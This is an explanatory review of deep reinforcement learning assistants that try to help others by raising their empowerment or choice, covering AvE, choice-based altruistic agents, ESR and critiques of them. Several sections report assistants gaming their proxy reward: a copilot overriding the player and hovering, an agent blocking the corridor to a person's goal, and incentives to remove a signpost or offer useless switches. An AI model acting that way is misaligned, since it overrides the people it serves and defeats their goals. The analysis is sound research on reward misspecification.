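# Deep reinforcement learning agents that help others by increasing their empowerment

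## Helping someone without knowing their goal

An assistive agent is a robot or program that shares an environment with someone and acts to make that person's task easier. Most designs use goal inference, in which the assistant watches what the person does, estimates what they want, and acts on that estimate. A less common approach is to train the assistant to increase what the person can bring about, without estimating their goal. The reasoning is that someone who can bring about more will more often get what they want, whatever that is. The usual measure of this ability is empowerment, a quantity from information theory that three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed in 2005. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used it as a training signal for assistants and tested the result with 20 people. Many experiments replace the person with a simulated agent, which papers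 call the human, the user or the leader. Here, "assisted agent" covers all of these.

### Why inferring the goal can fail

Researchers often formalise the problem as an assistance game, in which the assistant and the agent it helps share a reward function, a numerical score for how well things are going, but only the assisted agent knows what it is. The assistant has to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The same behaviour can fit different reward functions. Someone who walks past an open kitchen door may want nothing from the kitchen, or may want coffee and have missed the door. To choose between these explanations, the assistant needs a model of how people act on what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises two theoretical results about such models. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally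 impossible to infer the reward function and the behaviour model at the same time, and Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong behaviour model almost always yields a wrong reward function.

Some methods use richer models of people that allow for uncertainty or imperfect choices. Those reviewed in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still treat a person's way of acting as fixed, which is false of anyone still learning the task. A person may also have no settled goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, raise the concern that human goals can be ambiguous or even contradictory. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may not know their goals, or may change them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective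 for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite arguments that no amount of observation would identify human goals. All three papers present these problems as motivation, and none measures how often they make assistance worse in practice.

Goal inference can work beyond toy problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like game with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Their network predicts which block belongs at each location, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Real participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. But the assistant was trained on houses of the same general kind as the test houses, and with a model of human play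 built from recordings of five people. Models that instead treated people as plain reward maximisers predicted real players' actions badly. How well goal inference works therefore depends on the quality of its candidate goals and its model of the person, and an assistant in an unfamiliar setting may have neither.

### Two agents in one environment

The alternative uses standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step the environment is in some state, which includes details such as where everyone stands and which doors are open. Each agent picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in every state. The actions together, sometimes with an element of chance, produce the next state, and each agent receives a reward. Training adjusts a policy to increase the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂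 + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the estimate of future reward on which the policy is based.

In the simplest version of the assistance problem, only the assistant learns, while the assisted agent follows its own policy. If the assistant had access to the assisted agent's reward, it could train on that. Without that access, it needs a substitute reward that it can compute from the situation without reference to any goal.

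### Empowerment in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has 0. For outcomes with probabilities p, the general formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For an action A and a later state S it is

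I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

the uncertainty about the state beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. The subtraction matters. If a stranger tosses a coin to decide which of two rooms you wake up in, the room has 1 bit of entropy, yet nothing you do carries any information about it.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated the path from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel and defined the agent's empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

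E = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ).

Here A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions, Sₙ is what the agent senses after the last of them, and the horizon n is the number of steps the measure looks ahead. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it will do. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, explains that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all lead to the same perceived result, while an agent that can reliably bring about two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from.

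For example, suppose a person in a room with one door has two actions, stay or walk towards the door, and the horizon is one step.

- With the door closed, both actions end in the same room. H(S) is 0 however the person mixes the two actions, so empowerment is 0 bits.
- With the door open, staying ends in one room and walking ends in the other. The maximum comes when the person picks each action half the time: H(S) is then 1 bit, H(S | A) is 0, and empowerment is 1 bit.
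- If the door sticks half the time, walking no longer determines where the person ends up, and empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits.

We can add an assistant that is able to operate the door and whose reward is the person's empowerment. Opening the door gives it a reward of 1 bit, so it learns to do this without needing to know which room the person prefers.

An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment also has no reason to open doors that add no new destination. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that controls four doors, one of them too small for the person and two of them leading to the same place. Opening all four gains nothing over opening two, because the extra doors don't let the person reach anywhere else. Empowerment also depends on whether the agent can move nearby objects. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment for an agent on an open grid that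 could move in four directions or stand still. It was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, because the agent could reach 61 cells. Near a box that the agent could not push, empowerment fell to as low as 5.86 bits. Near a pushable box it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also decide where the box ended up, but this increase occurred only if the agent could sense the box.

The measure doesn't account for how useful the new options are. In the door example, the person gains the same 1 bit whether the second room is a kitchen or an empty cupboard. Heitzig and Potham therefore object that channel capacity can't be clearly interpreted as an ability to attain goals.

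### Potential influence and actual influence

Computing the maximum is hard outside small problems, and an assistant that only watches someone sees only how they actually behave. Several later papers therefore drop the maximum and use effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and future states under the agent's actual policy. The two measures can differ greatly. If the door is open and the person always walks through it, empowerment is still 1 bit, but effective empowerment is 0 because their action is certain and so carries no information. If they walk through nine times out of ten, effective empowerment is about 0.47 bits. It can never exceed the entropy of the agent's own actions, which makes it an awkward measure of help, since a person with a firm purpose is often predictable.

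Myers and colleagues still prefer it for two reasons. It needs only samples of current behaviour, and it counts influence over the states that the person's behaviour leads to, rather than every state they could reach.

The literature does not distinguish consistently between empowerment and effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and credits the key-holder with more of it even if that agent never chooses to leave. By the paper's own formula, a key that the agent's policy never uses adds no effective empowerment, so the example fits empowerment proper. The paper also classes AvE, a 2020 method by Du and colleagues, as a form of effective empowerment, whereas Myers and colleagues class it with work on the highest achievable value. The classification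 by Myers and colleagues fits better, because Du and colleagues define their quantity with the maximum in it and estimate it from random actions, not from the person's own.

### Assistance via Empowerment

AvE stands for Assistance via Empowerment. Du and colleagues give the assistant the reward

R = R_original + c · E_human,

where R_original covers whatever else the assistant should care about, such as avoiding collisions, E_human is its estimate of the assisted agent's empowerment in the current state, and the coefficient c sets the balance between them.

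On a small grid, Du and colleagues estimated E_human by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Without randomness in the environment, this equals empowerment, provided the samples find every reachable end state. Counting doesn't work for continuous positions, because practically every end position is distinct, and the established estimators were too slow for training with a person in the loop. Du and colleagues therefore used a rough proxy, the variance of the final states reached by repeatedly starting a simulator in the current state and playing random actions for a fixed number of steps. This proxy is not measured in bits, and it assumes that noise is much the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. Otherwise, the variance could be high just because turbulence scatters the end states, even where the person has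 little control.

The grid experiment compared the method with goal inference. A simulated person moved greedily toward a goal but was trapped by heavy blocks, which the assistant could move without being able to see the goal. The goal-inference assistant assigned a probability to each candidate goal and updated it after each of the person's moves. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate over 100 trials and the mean number of steps in the successful ones.

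| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
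| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

When the assistant had a short and correct list of possible goals, inferring the person's goal always succeeded and was quicker than increasing their empowerment. With a bad or very long list, inference failed in up to half the trials, always in roughly the same way. The assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither moved again before the trial timed out. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Some of the failure, however, came from the simulated person having no way to object. In the Minecraft study, people could break a misplaced block, and the assistant learned from the correction.

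The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a craft on a target site. An assistant, the copilot, could override the player's inputs. It saw the player's last 20 actions but not the landing site, and the variance proxy came from 10 random rollouts per state. With simulated pilots, the empowerment term helped most when control was erratic. A pilot who took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 8.5 per cent of rounds with an ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot with delayed reactions, the term made no real difference (38.4 against 37.3 per cent). Each of the 20 human participants then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in balanced order and without being told how the two differed. Du and colleagues report that participants landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds with the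 ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot.

That is a clear improvement on a hard game, but it is weaker evidence for goal-free help than it looks. Both copilots were trained with a reward for landing at the right site, even though they could not observe where it was, and empowerment was only a small bonus with a coefficient of 0.001. When Du and colleagues raised the coefficient too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a steady craft in mid-air can reach more positions than one on the ground. The survey answers were also mixed. Players agreed that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, and this result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also gave it a higher rating for having sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but that difference did not remain significant, which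 is disappointing for a method promoted for the control it gives people. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) lists the simple test domains and the noise assumptions among the paper's limitations, though the reviewers accepted it.

Later work was shaped by two weaknesses of AvE. One is that it needs a simulator, because the assistant has to repeatedly restart the world from its current state and try random actions to see where they lead. This is possible in a video game but not in a real kitchen. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn from watching alone, and replaced empowerment with simpler measures of how much choice the assisted agent has.

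The other weakness is that random rollouts become less informative as the environment grows. With five possible moves and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences, of which AvE samples ten or a thousand. Random motion also tends to stay near its starting point. On an open grid, 100 random steps typically end only about ten cells away. If the useful door lies at the end of a long, specific route, almost no rollout reaches it, so opening it barely changes the variance that the assistant is trying to raise. Myers and colleagues argue that this limits how far the method scales, and they estimate the person's influence with learned representations instead of rollouts.

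## Altruistic agents that maximize another agent's choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues (ICLR 2022) reward their assistant according to how much choice the assisted agent has, meaning roughly the number or variety of states it can reach. The intended behaviours include opening a door for someone or guarding them while they do their own task. They wanted helpful behaviour to emerge without any reward tied to the assisted agent's task, such as the landing reward in Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander test.

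### Three measures of choice

Discrete choice is a count. For a horizon of n steps and a current state s,

DCₙ(s) = the number of states the assisted agent can reach from s in n steps.

Du and colleagues had estimated empowerment on their grid with the logarithm of a count of reachable states. A plain count gives more weight to open spaces than a logarithm does. Going from 50 reachable states to 60 adds 10 to the count but only 0.26 bits to the logarithm, while going from two to four adds only 2 to the count but 1 bit to the logarithm.

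Counting also ignores how likely each state is. A door that jams 99 times in 100 still adds a room to the total. Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account by using the entropy of the state n steps ahead:

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s).

If a person always tries the jamming door, their entropic choice is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two rooms were equally likely. Entropic choice is at most the logarithm of the discrete count of reachable states, and equals it only when all those states are equally likely.

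Both measures require an estimate of where the assisted agent could be several steps from now, which gets expensive as the environment grows. Immediate choice looks only one step ahead. If each action leads to its own next state, with no element of chance, then the entropy of the next state is the entropy of the next action:

IC(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the assisted agent takes action a in state s. Computing this takes a single look at the agent's action probabilities. The assistant can still plan ahead, because it learns to maximize a discounted sum of immediate choice over future steps.

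The shortcut loses information about space. Someone who wanders at random has the same immediate choice in the middle of a locked room as in the middle of a field, since the same moves are open in both. The formula also assumes that different actions have different results. A prisoner in a cell one step wide who pushes against all four walls at random has 2 bits of action entropy but cannot go anywhere.

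### Separating the assistant's actions from the other agent's

With two agents in one environment, the state includes both of them. An assistant that maximized the plain entropy of the future state could therefore earn reward by moving about at random, which makes its own position hard to predict and helps nobody. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by conditioning entropic choice on the assistant's actions over the same n steps, written here as B:

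ECₙ(s) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | B, Sₜ = s) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ, B | Sₜ = s) − H(B | Sₜ = s).

The second form follows from the chain rule for entropy. It subtracts the uncertainty about the assistant's actions from the joint uncertainty about states and assistant actions, so the assistant gains nothing from acting erratically. This holds even when its erratic actions make the other agent's position unpredictable, as when it opens and shuts a door at random.

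Knowing the assistant's actions doesn't remove randomness that comes from the environment. Suppose wind blows a person into one of four rooms, each equally likely, whatever the person does. The future state has 2 bits of entropy, even when the assistant's actions are known. Knowing the person's actions doesn't reduce it either, so the person's empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The table compares this with three simpler cases.

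| Situation | Entropy of the future state | Entropic choice, given the assistant's actions | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, person stays or walks through with equal probability | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Door closed, assistant moves at random between two spots | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Assistant opens or shuts the door at random, person always walks towards it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
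| Wind blows the person into one of four rooms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

To get from entropic choice to effective empowerment, one subtracts the uncertainty that remains once both agents' actions are known:

effective empowerment = H(S | assistant's actions) − H(S | both agents' actions).

The second term is zero in a deterministic environment, so the two measures are equal. When outcomes depend partly on chance, an assistant that maximizes choice could have a reason to add randomness, for example by letting the wind in. AvE's variance proxy has much the same fault, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' simplification doesn't remove it.

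### Why more options should help

The case for maximizing someone's choice rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals tend to benefit from the same intermediate goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this idea for the standard single-agent reinforcement learning setting. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. If the agent maximizes its average reward over time, most reward functions also favour moving towards larger sets of possible final states.

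To see what "most" means here, suppose an agent must commit to one of two doors and then settle in a room behind it. The left-hand door leads to one room and the right-hand door to five. Assigning any six different values to the rooms in every possible order gives 720 reward functions, and in 600 of them the best room is behind the right-hand door. An assistant that could hold only one door open and knew nothing about the other agent's goal would therefore do well to choose the right-hand door.

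In the other 120 cases, the same assistant shuts the agent out of the room it most wanted. The theorem holds for most goals, but not necessarily for any particular one. Opening both doors would avoid the conflict, because an agent that chooses well can ignore an option it doesn't need. The conflict arises when the assistant has to give up some options to create others. "Most" also means most of a collection of reward functions in which every ordering of the rooms counts equally. Human goals are not spread so evenly. If the left door leads to the only kitchen in the building, many more than one person in six will want it.

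Another gap is that Turner and colleagues' theorem describes what an optimal agent would seek for itself, whereas an altruistic assistant gives options to another agent that may not notice them or know how to use them. In a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) pointed out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. They found that a weaker condition, retargetability, is enough to produce the tendency to seek power. Roughly, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it towards other outcomes. This result is more general, but it still doesn't establish that an imperfect agent benefits from options that another agent selects for it.

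*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal gives a complete ordering of the options an agent might face. In many situations, the options are unranked. Choice measures rank them anyway because they assign a number to every state. An assistant trained on these measures will therefore act on some rankings that instrumental convergence doesn't support.

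Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the power-seeking theorems do not establish a strong enough thesis to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. Altruistic assistance needs only the weaker thesis that extra options usually help. But training pushes the assistant to give the other agent as much choice as possible, and the usefulness of keeping options open does not imply that more choice is always better.

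### The blocked corridor

The first experiments used small gridworlds, in which agents move from cell to cell. One was called Dead End, and in another, Door, the assistant can open a door for the assisted agent. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimated choice from the transitions that the assistant observed. They reported results for horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7.

The horizon applies within each measurement of choice, while the discount factor weights the measurements made at later moments. With a discount factor of 0.1, choice three steps from now has a thousandth of the weight of choice now, so the assistant is close to greedy. With 0.7, it has about a third of the weight, so preventing a future loss of choice becomes worthwhile.

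With a short horizon and the high discount factor, the assistant blocked the corridor that led to the assisted agent's goal. Corridors score low when choice is measured over only a few steps. In three steps, an agent that can also stand still can reach 7 cells from the middle of a long corridor one cell wide, compared with 25 in an open room. An assistant that values the agent's choice over the next several steps therefore has a reason to keep it in the room. A longer horizon weakens that reason, at least on a small map, because an agent in the corridor can then get back to the room or out the far end within the horizon. A lower discount factor also weakens it, because the assistant no longer plans far enough ahead to block the agent.

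Preserving an agent's options helps with most goals, but in this case it did harm. The goal was in a place with few nearby states, so the assistant protected the agent's options by keeping it away from the goal. Du and colleagues' goal-inference assistant had obstructed the goal by mistake, but here the assistant's reward favoured obstructing it.

AvE served as a baseline in the same gridworlds and did worse in the main results, where it failed either Door or Dead End at every horizon listed. But in an appendix that covers more horizons, AvE passed both tasks with a horizon of two. So AvE was sensitive to its horizon in these tasks, and the choice-based assistant was also sensitive to its settings. These results don't show that only one of the two objectives can solve the tasks.

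This sensitivity matters more for goal-free assistance than for ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers usually tune a horizon or discount factor by checking which value gives the best performance, which they can do in a gridworld because they know where the goal is. When an assistant helps someone whose goal is unspecified, they have no such score to tune against. They can't detect the problem from the assistant's own reward either, because blocking the corridor increases that reward.

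### Foraging, Tag and a resource game

The larger experiments used immediate choice. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect apples. Each agent and each apple has a level, and the agents next to an apple can pick it up only if their levels add up to at least the apple's level. An agent can therefore collect some apples only if a partner comes to the right place and helps at the right time.

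Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether immediate choice reflects this kind of help by measuring it with different partners. The assisted agent's immediate choice was 19.1 per cent of its maximum with a partner that acted at random and 55.3 per cent with a cooperative one. This is probably because an agent without help gets stuck beside an apple it can't lift and keeps repeating the same action. An assistant that learned from immediate choice alone performed almost as well as a supervised one trained on the foraging task's own reward.

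This is good evidence that the signal can teach cooperation in this game. But maximizing the signal fully would be a mistake, because an agent reaches 100 per cent only when it is equally likely to take every available action, and acting that way is a poor method of collecting apples. Even with a cooperative partner, the assisted agent was far from 100 per cent because it favoured actions that took it where it needed to go.

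In Tag, pursuers chase a fleeing agent through a continuous space while three assistants try to protect it. Assistants that maximized the fleeing agent's immediate choice protected it better than supervised assistants did. This result is the main evidence for the paper's claim that unsupervised agents sometimes outperform agents trained explicitly to cooperate.

Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute the result to dense reward. A supervised assistant learns from captures, which happen only occasionally, so it gets little guidance in between. Immediate choice changes at every step, so the assistant learns at once whether a movement made the fleeing agent freer. This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the comparison can prove. No assistant could prevent more captures than one that had learned to do so perfectly, so the supervised assistants lost because they had not learned their task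 well. A reward for the distance between the pursuers and the fleeing agent might have helped them in the same way. The comparison therefore supports choice as a training signal more than as a goal. The researchers also adjusted the game for the experiment, so the result may not apply to standard Tag.

Immediate choice also suits Tag unusually well, because a fleeing agent's unpredictability is a reasonable sign that it is safe. A competent agent becomes predictable when a pursuer is close, since only one or two directions are safe. If the assistants hold the pursuers off, many directions are equally good and the agent's next move is harder to guess.

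The last experiment, a resource game in the appendix, went back to estimating choice from observed transitions. The failure rate was 0.336 with a random assistant, 0.081 with a supervised one, and between 0.071 and 0.082 with the choice-based assistants. Choice-based help thus reduced the failure rate by at least three quarters compared with random help. The choice-based assistants performed comparably to the supervised one, and the results varied too much for the small differences between them to be meaningful.

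### What the assistant has to know

The paper says its method can learn from observation, without external supervision. This holds in the gridworlds and the resource game, where the assistant used only transitions it could observe. In foraging and Tag, however, the training program read the action probabilities directly from the assisted agent's policy and used their entropy to compute the assistant's reward. The assistant still received no information about the other agent's goal or reward, but its training relied on exact action probabilities, which nobody can supply for a person.

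One could replace that account with a model trained to predict the person's next action. The Foraging and Tag experiments did not include this substitute. If the model lacks relevant information about the person, its predictions will be less certain, which raises its estimate of their immediate choice. For example, an assistant that can't see a person's shopping list would assign their route through a supermarket more entropy than it really has, so part of the reward would reflect the assistant's ignorance rather than the person's freedom.

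Even with a perfect model, a more basic difficulty remains, because immediate choice falls when the assisted agent knows what to do. A walker at a crossroads who doesn't know which of four roads leads to the station is equally likely to take any of them, so the walker's immediate choice is 2 bits. If a signpost changes the probabilities to 0.97 for one road and 0.01 for each of the others, immediate choice drops to about 0.24 bits. An assistant rewarded only for immediate choice would therefore earn more reward by removing the signpost.

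Discrete choice doesn't have this fault, since the walker can take any of the four roads with or without the sign. The fault arises in measures based on what an agent is likely to do, and it affects some tasks more than others. Tag mostly avoids it because danger narrows the fleeing agent's options. Someone writing a letter or cooking a familiar dish, however, is predictable because they know what to do, which matters for later work on coding assistants that reuses next-action entropy. Effective empowerment, the basis of Myers and colleagues' method, isn't entirely free of the problem either, since the signpost also limits it to at most 0.24 bits.

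## Estimating human empowerment with contrastive learning

AvE needed a simulator that it could restart repeatedly. Myers and colleagues' method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), instead uses recordings of the assistant and the assisted agent acting together. A successor representation describes a situation by the states that tend to follow it. ESR learns one representation that includes the assisted agent's current action and another that omits it. The difference between them indicates how much the action affected what came later.

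### How ESR computes its reward

The objective is the discounted sum of effective empowerment,

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the assisted agent's action, and s⁺ is a state from some later moment. A random draw decides how much later. Each extra step is less likely by a factor of γ, so with γ = 0.9 the gap averages about ten steps. Klyubin and colleagues' measure covers a whole sequence of actions, whereas each term here concerns a single action, after which both agents carry on as usual.

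Computing this directly would require the probability of every possible future state, which is hard to learn in a large environment. Contrastive learning substitutes an easier task, picking out the state that really followed from a set of candidates. ESR trains three neural networks, each of which outputs a vector (a list of 100 numbers in the gridworld experiments):

- φ(s, b, a) represents the current state with both agents' actions, where b is the assistant's.
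- φ′(s, b) represents the current state with the assistant's action only.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a future state.

Training draws a batch of moments from the recordings, each paired with a state that followed it. The inner product of two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) scores how well a moment and a future state match. The InfoNCE loss turns the scores into probabilities, and training increases

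log [exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ)],

where xᵢ is the vector for moment i, yᵢ is the vector for its true future, and the sum runs over all the futures in the batch. A second term does the same in reverse, picking the right moment for each future.

Favouring common states doesn't help, because they also turn up among the wrong candidates. The best possible score is the logarithm of how much more likely a future is after this moment than in general. After ideal training, and up to a constant in each case,

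φ·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, b, a) / P(s⁺)] and φ′·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, b) / P(s⁺)].

Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(s⁺) and gives the assistant's reward:

(φ − φ′)·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, b, a) / P(s⁺ | s, b)].

For example, suppose a person in a kitchen takes one of two actions equally often. The first leads to a finished soup with probability 0.8 and the second never does, so the overall probability of soup is 0.4. If the person takes the first action and soup follows, the assistant receives a reward of log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. If no soup follows, it receives log₂(0.2/0.6), or −1.58 bits. Averaged over both actions and both outcomes, the reward is 0.61 bits, which is the mutual information between the action and the outcome.

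Myers and colleagues also interpret mutual information geometrically, as the distance from the average future to the future of the most distinctive action. In the soup example, that distance is 0.74 bits, but the mutual information is 0.61 bits. They are equal only if the person chooses actions with the probabilities that maximise the mutual information, so the interpretation fits empowerment proper better than effective empowerment.

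The assistant repeatedly acts alongside the assisted agent, stores what happened, updates the three networks, and then updates its policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It never has to reset the environment or consider a list of goals. Unlike an assistant that maximises entropic choice, it gains nothing by letting in wind that scatters people. The unknown constants shift every reward by the same amount, which is harmless in episodes of fixed length. If the assistant could end an episode early, the shift could give it a reason to do so or to prolong the episode.

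### Does more influence mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem that they describe as the first formal link, to their knowledge, between maximising empowerment and maximising reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

Here J is the assisted agent's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The theorem assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward it can expect afterwards. A higher β makes the agent pick good actions more reliably, and with β = 0 it acts at random. If one action's Q is 0.5 higher than another's, the better action is about 2.7 times as likely with β = 2 and about 148 times as likely with β = 10.

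The inequality guarantees a reward of at least (e/β)√E. This minimum increases with effective empowerment, but for the same effective empowerment, it is lower for a more rational agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent's possible reward functions are spread uniformly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that γ is close enough to 1, which means a very long horizon.

According to the proof, over a long enough horizon, the distribution of future states no longer depends on the current action. The action can then predict the future only by revealing the agent's goal, which affects both its current action and the states it visits later. Influence therefore can't exceed the information that actions carry about the goal. The next step is that actions carrying much information about the goal must be well chosen, so reward must be high.

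The first step removes the kind of influence that an assistant is supposed to provide. Opening a door helps because the person's next move then determines which room they end up in, but in the limit that move has no effect on where they end up. The assistant in the experiments planned with γ = 0.9, which is far from the limit.

Reachability alone doesn't guarantee the limit either. Suppose someone walks from a hall into one of three rooms and never leaves it. Every room is reachable from the hall, but the first action determines where the person stays. If β is 0.5, the person chooses almost at random, and effective empowerment is close to ln 3, or 1.1 in the natural units the theorem uses. The left side of the inequality is then about 1.05, but the right side can't exceed 0.18, so the theorem fails in this case.

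The proof needs the stronger condition that the effects of every action eventually fade. But it also scales rewards so that their total never exceeds 1. If effects fade, a single action hardly changes that total over a very long horizon, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β acts almost at random. Its influence then shrinks towards zero, so we can learn little from the theorem about a person who acts with purpose.

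Assuming that rewards are spread uniformly is a separate problem, because it makes the position of a crumb as likely to matter as the soup. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on ESR, studied this assumption for an agent's own empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They proved that when rewards are spread uniformly over finitely many states, an agent that picks the best of its learned skills for a new task earns an average reward of at least about half the mutual information between skills and future states. When rewards are spread unevenly, influence can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is arbitrarily close to zero. The same can happen in continuous spaces, where an agent may reach many distinguishable spots that are very close together and worth almost the same.

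### Influence that serves no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how much a person's influence can differ from their ability to achieve their goals. An assistant can either let a person enter any of four rooms, each of which is a possible goal, or block the rooms and let the person flip seven switches that serve no goal. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 3.70 bits with the rooms and 9 bits with the switches. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person can't achieve any of their goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

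Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this result to the whole line of work on goal-free assistance, including ESR. But the result concerns a person's maximum possible influence, while ESR uses effective empowerment, which measures their actual influence. If the four goals are equally likely, a person who always heads for their goal has 2 bits of influence with the rooms and 0 bits with the switches, which they never touch, so effective empowerment correctly favours the rooms.

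This protection depends on how the person behaves. In a one-step version, suppose they try a door half the time and flip a random switch the other half. Effective empowerment is then 2.0 bits with the rooms and 2.4 bits with the switches. If they want the same room every time, effective empowerment with the rooms falls to 1 bit, because their choice of door is predictable. An assistant trained with someone who often flips switches at random, or who has one fixed goal, could therefore still choose the switches.

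A second result does cover effective empowerment. Suppose a person has two possible goals and achieves whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other goal's outcome, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal, but the success rate falls to zero. A measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal cannot detect this change. ESR gives an assistant no reason to prefer either the working controls or the rewired ones.

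The proof assumes that the person keeps behaving as before, but a real person would probably notice and start steering left to go right. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Reddy, Levine and Dragan described a version of this problem in 2022, when they noted that shuffling an interface's keys doesn't change the mutual information between commands and results. To address this, the 2022 objective includes an extra term that relies on people giving noisier commands through a confusing interface. Levine and Dragan later co-authored the ESR paper, but ESR's reward has no such term.

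These examples don't show how often things go wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a simulated person always took the best action for their goal. The state with the most actual influence was also the best state for achieving goals in 41.8 per cent of environments, compared with 2 per cent by chance. On average, the best state for achieving goals ranked at the 96th percentile for influence. So influence and the ability to achieve goals are usually high in the same states, at least in these simulations, which contained no useless switches or scrambled controls.

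Myers and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A couple who choose to have a child will have fewer options for where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having the child. This resembles the blocked corridor in Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworld, where the way to the goal leads through states with fewer options. Effective empowerment counts only the options that people use, but many commitments reduce those too.

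### Moving blocks and making soup

Myers and colleagues first ran experiments in a version of Du and colleagues' gridworld in which the assistant moves blocks one cell at a time. They tested 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks and averaged the results over 20 training runs with different random seeds. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, and AvE learned faster. With five or more, ESR did significantly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two baselines that inferred the human's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

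The paper attributes these failures to scale, but the experiment doesn't show whether AvE's reward was hard to estimate or was misleading the assistant. Adding blocks does make the problem larger. On a 5 × 5 grid, two blocks can be arranged in 300 ways and ten blocks in about 3.3 million. But the usual objection to AvE is that random rollouts rarely reach distant places, and a grid of 25 cells has no very distant places. The assistant also did worse than random, which suggests that the reward was misleading it.

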